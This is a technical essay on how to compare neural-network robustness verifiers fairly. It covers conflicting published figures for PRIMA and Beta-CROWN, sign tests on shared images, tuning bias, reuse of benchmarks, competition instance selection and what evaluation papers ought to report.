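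The published figures for CNN-A-Mix conflict. PRIMA's developers report 57 proofs for PRIMA and 43 for Beta-CROWN, both in their preprint and in the version published in 2022. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich lists only 50 for PRIMA in the ERAN documentation, apparently on the same images. The documented run averaged 21 seconds per image and the published one 53, so the lower PRIMA count may come from a setting that uses less computation, but the SRI Lab doesn't explain the difference.

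The seven images affect how convincing PRIMA's lead is. With 57 proofs, PRIMA leads by 14, which is convincing even if the verifiers disagreed as often as they could have. With 50, it leads by seven, which passes the test only if Beta-CROWN proved at most three images that PRIMA did not.

The final version of *Beta-CROWN* includes another comparison on the same two networks, using the first 200 CIFAR-10 images. Beta-CROWN's developers ran a June 2021 version of PRIMA themselves. The table shows their percentages as counts and gives the smallest and largest possible $p$ for the leader in each row.

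| Network | Images | Beta-CROWN | PRIMA | Upper bound | Possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv | Random 100 | 46 | 43 | 83 | 0.125 to 0.41 |
| CNN-A-Mix, published paper | Random 100 | 43 | 57 | 68 | Below 0.001 to 0.014 |
| CNN-A-Mix, ERAN documentation | Random 100 | 43 | 50 | 69 | 0.008 to 0.19 |
| CNN-B-Adv | First 200 | 93 | 76 | 130 | Below 0.001 to 0.047 |
| CNN-A-Mix | First 200 | 83 | 75 | 106 | 0.004 to 0.17 |

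Beta-CROWN's lead on CNN-B-Adv is now 17 images, which is convincing whatever the discordant counts were. On CNN-A-Mix, the order has reversed.

The reversal may have come partly from the software, which probably changed along with the images. Beta-CROWN proved 62% to 63% of the CNN-A-Mix images that survived the attack on the random hundred, and 78% on the first 200. Its share on CNN-B-Adv also rose, from 55% to 72%. PRIMA's share on CNN-A-Mix was nearly the same in the ERAN documentation (72%) and the later run (71%). Improvements to Beta-CROWN or a different time limit would explain this pattern better than an unlucky draw of images, although the two groups may also have used attacks of different strength.

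A larger shared set of images ranks verifiers much more reliably. The Beta-CROWN paper also reports results on nine of ERAN's networks, using the same 1,000 images that earlier papers had used for kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA. Beta-CROWN ties with PRIMA on one network, where both verify every image on which the attack failed, and leads on the other eight. Its smallest lead, on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, is 17 images (46.3% against 44.6%). Even if the two verifiers disagreed on as many of those images as possible, $p$ would be only about 0.014, so the discordant counts aren't needed to tell which did better.

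### DeepZ against DeepPoly

In the SRI Lab's figures for the large MNIST network ConvBig, DeepZ proves 79% of the candidate images robust at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly proves 78%. There are at most a hundred candidates, so DeepZ leads by one image. The sign test gives a lead of one a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.5, whether the verifiers disagree on one image or on 31, so this result is no evidence of which would prove more images in general.

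DeepZ verified more of the same images than DeepPoly, so it must have verified at least one that DeepPoly could not. That one image is enough to show that DeepPoly is not always at least as precise as DeepZ.

At ε = 0.3 the order reverses, with 43% for DeepPoly and 37% for DeepZ. This six-image lead would pass the test if DeepZ proved at most one image that DeepPoly did not, and fail if it proved two or more. At ε = 0.1 both have 97%. The SRI Lab calls DeepPoly "overall more precise", which is a fair summary of its results across several networks, but a comparison on ConvBig at a single radius could have favored DeepZ, DeepPoly or neither, depending on the radius.

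NNV's developers also reported single-image leads. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) compared NNV's method with their own re-implementation of DeepPoly's on 100 MNIST images that their networks classified correctly. The attacker could darken bright pixels. On the smallest network, with the narrowest range of changes, NNV's method led by 87 to 86, 78 to 77 and 73 to 72. These leads are not independent, because one image could account for all three. On the medium network, the largest gap was 88 to 38, which is conclusive for those settings no matter how much the two sets of verified images overlapped.

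### When the direction needs no test

Sometimes we can prove that one verifier is at least as good as another. Beta-CROWN extends an older method, CROWN, by adding an adjustable number for each ReLU it has split. If these numbers are all zero, it computes the same bound as CROWN. Any other permitted values also give a valid bound, and Beta-CROWN searches for the values that give the highest one. With everything else unchanged, the best bound it finds need never be worse than CROWN's, so $b$ should be zero.

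PRIMA has a similar relationship with DeepPoly for a simpler reason. It runs DeepPoly first and starts its own slower analysis only if DeepPoly fails, so it proves everything that DeepPoly proves.

A sign test would be pointless in such cases. If theory guarantees that A proves everything B does, a single extra proof establishes that A is better on some images. Only the size of the gain remains uncertain. With $b = 0$, the gain is the share of images that only A proves, and it has an ordinary margin of error. Three extra proofs in a hundred are compatible with a true gain of about 0.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Where the true gain falls in that range matters to a reader deciding whether to accept a verifier that takes ten times as long.

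The guarantee has to cover the programs as people run them, because a method with tighter bounds may run out of time on an image that a faster one proves robust, and rounding errors can affect both. There is no fixed theoretical order between PRIMA and Beta-CROWN, since PRIMA analyses groups of ReLUs together while Beta-CROWN splits them one by one. Each may prove robustness on images where the other can't.

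### Tuning on the reported images

Shared images remove differences in difficulty, but the comparison can still be unfair if one group tuned its verifier on those images. Most verifiers have settings, such as how many ReLUs to analyse together or how long to search. Tuning can't make a sound verifier produce a false proof, but it can select settings that happen to suit these hundred images and would do less well on others, while the older verifier runs with settings that nobody tuned for those images.

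PRIMA's developers may have tuned it on images that they also used to evaluate it. In the preprint, they write that they tuned the sizes of its ReLU groupings empirically, but they don't say on which images. The published version compares 14 settings on the first 100 MNIST test images, and the number of images proved robust ranges from 21 to 60. This comparison uses the same small network on which PRIMA later proves robustness for 510 of the first 1,000 images. The developers therefore tried settings on images that they also reported results for, though they may have chosen the final settings in some other way.

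If tuning had inflated the result, PRIMA should do worse on images outside the study. With the setting that seems to match the final one, it proved 54 of the first hundred, which would leave 456 proved among the next 900, or 50.7%. A difference of about three points could easily arise by chance with a hundred images. Tuning had no visible effect on this network, but a hundred images are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

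A group could avoid the problem by tuning its verifier on separate images, such as training images or test images 101 to 200, and running it on the first hundred only once.

### Choosing ε where the verifiers differ

For networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, the PRIMA paper reports choosing a radius ε at which DeepPoly proved fewer than half of the regions. Across eight MNIST networks, DeepPoly proved robustness for between 16 and 43 of 100 images, and PRIMA for between 14 and 34 more.

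This is a reasonable way to see a difference, and PRIMA's construction already guarantees the direction of that difference. But the size of the lead depends on the chosen radius, and an average of such leads would exaggerate what a user gains at radii where DeepPoly already does well. Where theory doesn't determine the order, as with DeepZ and DeepPoly on ConvBig, the choice of radius can also decide which verifier wins. Reporting results at several radii, fixed before anyone runs the new verifier, would make the comparison easier to judge.

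### Many papers, one set of images

Four verifiers, from kPoly to Beta-CROWN, were tested on the same 1,000 images. This reuse is much easier to document than any harm from it. Researchers publish the versions that beat earlier results, so over many papers some of the progress could come from methods that suit these particular images. The Bonferroni correction can't fully account for this, because it requires a count of all the comparisons, including the failed ones that nobody published.

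Apparently no study from 2025 or 2026 measures how far verifiers have overfitted to their benchmarks. Yadav and Bottou's results are mildly reassuring, since MNIST classifiers kept their ranking after 25 years of test set reuse, but those classifiers were tested on a hundred times as many images.

A more visible effect of reuse is that benchmarks run out of unsolved cases. *Beta-CROWN* also lists results for ten earlier methods on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The better of Beta-CROWN's two versions timed out on 3%, 2% and 0% of the problems. A new verifier could therefore solve at most three more on any of these networks. The sign test requires at least five wins and no losses, so only running time could still show that the new verifier is better.

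### Other networks and other data

The result of a sign test on images generalises to more images of the same kind, for the same network and ε. It does not show how the verifiers would compare on another network, because all hundred images were run through the same one.

The ranking of kPoly and OptC2V depends on the network, even when both are tested on the same 1,000 images. kPoly leads on one small MNIST network (44.1% to 42.9%) and is barely ahead on a CIFAR-10 network (39.9% to 39.8%). OptC2V leads on the other five MNIST networks, by as much as 43.6% to 34.7%. A paper that tested only the first MNIST network could have reported the opposite ranking from one that tested the other five.

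The choice of networks can also depend on which ones the available code handles correctly. The PRIMA paper compares PRIMA with Beta-CROWN on only two networks because, it reports, Beta-CROWN's public version gave unsound results on ERAN's networks. Of those two, each verifier did better on one. Beta-CROWN's developers later published results on nine of ERAN's networks, and PRIMA did not lead on any of them.

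The ranking may change again on different data. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set. Their new digits came from the same collection as the old ones, so their results don't show whether rankings would survive such a change. A verifier's lead on handwritten digits is likewise weak evidence that it would lead on photographs or medical scans, where the networks and the relevant radii are different.

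## Which images do other evaluations use?

Some evaluations verify the full test set. Others draw images at random, take them at regular intervals or pick them for their difficulty. Verifying the full set removes sampling error and any effect of the file's order, but needs a hundred times as many verifier runs as the first hundred images. Picking by difficulty shows the differences between verifiers more clearly, but the percentage verified no longer estimates certified accuracy. On MNIST, taking 50 images from each half of the file represents both groups of writers and needs no more runs than the first hundred.

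### The full test set

Full test sets are most practical in certified training, which trains networks to be provably robust, because such networks are often quick to verify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) introduced the complete verifier MIPVerify in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and used it to settle every MNIST test image for several networks. On a small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the 10,000 images and proved the rest robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the network misclassifies without any change, so C is 9,811 and V is 9,562. Certified accuracy is 95.6%, and the verified share of candidates is 97.5%.

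That run took about ten hours on eight processors. Verifying the same architecture trained on adversarial examples took 39 times as long per image, about 16 days for the test set, and still left 300 images undecided at the 20-minute time limit. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of ReLUs that a small change to the image might switch on or off. The first network had about 121 of these per image, and the second had about 546.

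Exact results also show how many images with adversarial examples an attack can miss. On the first network, a standard attack missed 27 such images. On a network tested at ε = 0.4, it missed 976, so the attack's upper bound would have been almost ten percentage points too high.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, also report every MNIST and CIFAR-10 result on all 10,000 test images. They gave a complete verifier ten minutes per image, tried a looser method if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. Their "verified error rate" therefore includes images that were misclassified, shown to be attackable or left undecided, and subtracting it from 100% gives certified accuracy. Their best MNIST result at ε = 0.3 is an error rate of 8.05%, or 91.95% certified accuracy. For one of the older networks in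 their comparison, the only uncertainty about the error rate on these 10,000 images comes from the 58 that timed out at that radius, so the true rate could be up to 0.58 points lower.

The full test set is itself a sample, so the 4.38% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points as an estimate for new digits. This assumes that the new digits come from the same mix of writers.

The practice continues, for example in a run over the full test set on six networks for a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. The competition itself was much more limited. Ladner and colleagues list 60 instances for those six networks, with an average of six minutes each.

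### A random sample that stays fixed

A group that lacks the compute to verify the full test set can draw a random sample once and publish the list, as Beta-CROWN did with the images that PRIMA later used. Certified accuracy on the sample is an unbiased estimate of certified accuracy on the full test set if misclassified images stay in the denominator. With a hundred images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points when certified accuracy is near 50%.

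Fixing the sample makes the sampling error the same for everyone without making it smaller. If the sample includes too many hard images, every later paper that uses it will report figures that are too low. Fresh samples would average this error out over many papers, but no two verifiers would then be tested on the same images.

A common set of images is worth using despite that drawback when the comparison is broad. One example is the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for their survey, which runs more than 20 methods of verifying and training networks through one open-source toolbox.

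### Images at regular intervals

Subsampling also makes sense when the images are large. Verifiers like DeepPoly don't scale to the big networks that classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Randomized smoothing* does, because it replaces the network's single prediction with a vote. It adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that the network gives most often.

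Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the picture can change before the vote could turn. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability at least $p$, which must be more than one half, the vote is stable within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.977, R is about 1. The distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels, so these percentages can't be compared with figures for a per-pixel ε.

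To estimate $p$, Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which takes about 42 hours at that rate, but only 500 ImageNet images, which take about 15 hours. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier was correct and certified on 49% of the 500 images, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because $p$ is an estimate. Over 500 images, this gives at most half a wrong certificate on average, which is far less than the margin of error.

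An evaluation can take every hundredth image, which spreads the sample over the whole file. If the file is sorted by class or by writer, the sample contains each group in nearly the same proportion as the full file. The sample's certified accuracy then estimates the full file's about as well as a random sample's would, and sometimes better.

Sampling at a fixed interval fails if the file has a repeating pattern that matches the interval. In most of the MNIST training file, digits written by students alternate with digits written by employees. If they alternate strictly, taking every hundredth image selects only one group, while taking every 101st selects from both groups in turn. The MNIST test file has all of one group followed by all of the other, so an interval of 100 is safe there.

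### Instances chosen for a competition

The annual verification competition limits each benchmark to six hours of total running time, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. The teams that propose the benchmarks choose the images, and their rules differ. Ladner and colleagues describe several in the 2026 report:

| Benchmark | Instances | How the proposers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | Random 100 for each of two networks, without images that a simple verifier can prove |
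| TinyImageNet | 200 | Random 200 for one network, with a similar filter |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | Random 100 for each of two networks, without easily proved or successfully attacked images |
| Traffic signs | 45 | Three random images for each of three networks, at five radii each |

None of these sets gives certified accuracy. In the first three, the filter removes images that would have counted as successes. In the fourth, at most nine images produce 45 instances, and a percentage over all 45 instances would average across five radii.

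The competition's organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, even if it left most instances undecided. The scores therefore don't estimate certified accuracy either.

Removing images with known adversarial examples also makes faulty verifiers harder to detect. If a verifier "proves" such an image robust, it is clearly wrong, but this check is possible only if the image is still in the set. The CIFAR-100 benchmark therefore keeps some of these images, which make up about 18% of its instances. The vision transformer benchmark excludes most of them, and its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

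A set chosen for difficulty can still yield an estimate of certified accuracy if the proposers publish how many images each filter removed. Here is an invented example with a test set of 10,000:

| Outcome of the quick checks (invented figures) | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 2,000 |
| Proved by a simple verifier | 4,500 |
| Refuted by an attack | 1,500 |
| Left over | 2,000 |

Suppose a slow verifier proves 30 of 100 images drawn at random from the last group. That 30% describes only hard images. But the simple verifier has already proved 45% of the test set, and 30% of the remaining fifth adds six points, so the two verifiers together would prove about 51%. The 30% has a margin of error of nine points, which becomes 1.8 points on the total because the last group is only a fifth of the images. A random hundred from the whole test set would have a margin of almost ten points. The filters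 settle the other four fifths, and they take little enough compute to run on every image.

Difficulty also changes as verifiers improve. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then two quick methods of bounding the scores. It finished ninth of 13. Its developer suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved if SuperSimple can settle almost all of it.

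Some benchmarks allow new test inputs to be drawn. One that uses aircraft sensor data instead of images comes with a script that picks inputs at random, using an adjustable seed. According to Kaulen and colleagues, participants in the 2025 competition had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. Where those sets are new draws, a team can still tune its tool to a network, but not to the inputs that determine its score. The drawback of any new draw is that older verifiers have to be run again.

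### A hundred images on each of 79 networks

A study can also use its computing time to test more networks instead of more images. König's (2025) Leiden University thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compares eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks collected from earlier work. He sampled 100 images for each network and allowed an hour for each attempt. The experiments took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. Full test sets would have taken a hundred times as long at the same average time per image.

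This design addresses the problem that a ranking of verifiers on one network may not hold on another, whichever images are used. König criticises the field for testing verifiers on a few benchmarks, which the verifiers' developers often created for that purpose, and against baselines chosen for unclear reasons. He writes that several methods are described as the state of the art although no one has compared them directly.

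His main results count the instances that a verifier "solved", by a proof or by a counterexample, and that percentage can be nearly the same for very different networks. These are his figures for ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with three verifiers that run on a GPU:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Solved by at least one verifier | 2,308 | 2,364 |
| Of these, proved robust | 2,180 | 102 |
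| Of these, refuted | 128 | 2,262 |

The verifiers solved 92% of the MNIST instances and 95% of the CIFAR-10 ones, but proved 87% robust on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Using one radius for all 79 networks makes the study easy to describe, but the radius chosen, 0.012 (about 3/255), is too large for most of these CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 comparison therefore mostly measures how well the verifiers find counterexamples. König also appears to have counted an instance as proved when verifiers contradicted each other, which may make the proof counts slightly too high.

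The study's most useful finding is how much the verifiers complement each other. König counts the instances that each verifier alone solved, which extends the idea of discordant images to more than two verifiers. Among the five CPU verifiers, VeriNet solved 1,799 of the 2,500 MNIST instances and Neurify only 871. Yet Neurify solved 26 instances that none of the other four did, and VeriNet solved 16 such instances. Among the GPU verifiers, α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances (2,247), but none that both of the others missed.

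On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828 instances and the rival tool BaDNB solved 2,332, even though α,β-CROWN won both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. König ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user might, while competitors adapt theirs to the benchmarks, so both comparisons are fair but test different things.

A hundred images per network are enough for these totals, because the large gaps span 25 networks. For any single network, the margin of error is as wide as it would be with any other random hundred images.

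### Fifty images from each half of MNIST

If an evaluation can test only a hundred MNIST images, the simplest improvement is to take 50 written by students and 50 written by employees. The first 50 images will do for the students, whose digits are in random order. The employees' digits are grouped by writer, so it is better to take every hundredth image from 5,002 to 9,902.

The table uses GPUPoly's results on the normally trained 6×500 network to estimate what this could gain. It assumes that the 66.8% from the first 500 images holds for all the students' digits. The "typical error" is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

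| Images | Runs | Expected result | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 | 66.8% | −6.1 | 7.7 |
| Random 100 | 100 | 72.9% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 50 from each half | 100 | 72.9% | 0 | 4.4 |
| First 1,000 | 1,000 | 66.8% | −6.1 | 6.3 |
| Full test set | 10,000 | 72.9% | 0 | 0 |

The balanced hundred comes closer than the first thousand, with a tenth as many images. It isn't meaningfully more accurate than a random hundred, but anyone can select the same images without a seed.

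The gain depends on the size of the bias. If the bias were only two points, the low end of the estimated range, the first thousand images would be the better choice, and for the DiffAI-trained network balancing would change almost nothing. Balancing adds no work to a new experiment, but comparing the results with older verifiers requires running those verifiers on the 50 new images.

On CIFAR-10, researchers could take ten images from each class so that an unusual number of cats or trucks would not affect the result.

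### What a paper needs to report

Whatever images a group chooses, readers can recompute its figures if the paper or its code includes the following:

- the index of each image and the file it comes from, including whether the count starts at 0 or 1;
- the number of images evaluated (N), classified correctly (C) and proved robust (V), for each network and ε;
- the outcome for each image and verifier, with the time limit;
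- if the authors filtered the images, the number that each filter removed, and the attack they used.

An evaluation should report timeouts separately from program errors. In the Leiden study, most of the MNIST instances that Neurify failed to solve belonged to networks whose input format it couldn't read, so these failures are little evidence of how tight its bounds are.

Here are six lines of such a record, with invented results:

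| Index (from 0) | Classified correctly? | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Proved | Proved |
| 1 | Yes | Proved | Timeout |
| 2 | No | Not run | Not run |
| 3 | Yes | Refuted | Refuted |
| 4 | Yes | Timeout | Proved |
| 5 | Yes | Proved | Program error |

N is 6 and C is 5. Verifier A has three proofs, for a certified accuracy of 50% and a verified share of candidates of 60%. Verifier B has two, for 33% and 40%. Only A proves images 1 and 5, and only B proves image 4. With these per-image results, a reader can run a sign test, which the totals alone don't allow, and can see that one of A's two wins came from a program error. A later group that keeps only some of these images can reuse their lines and run the older verifiers on just the new images.
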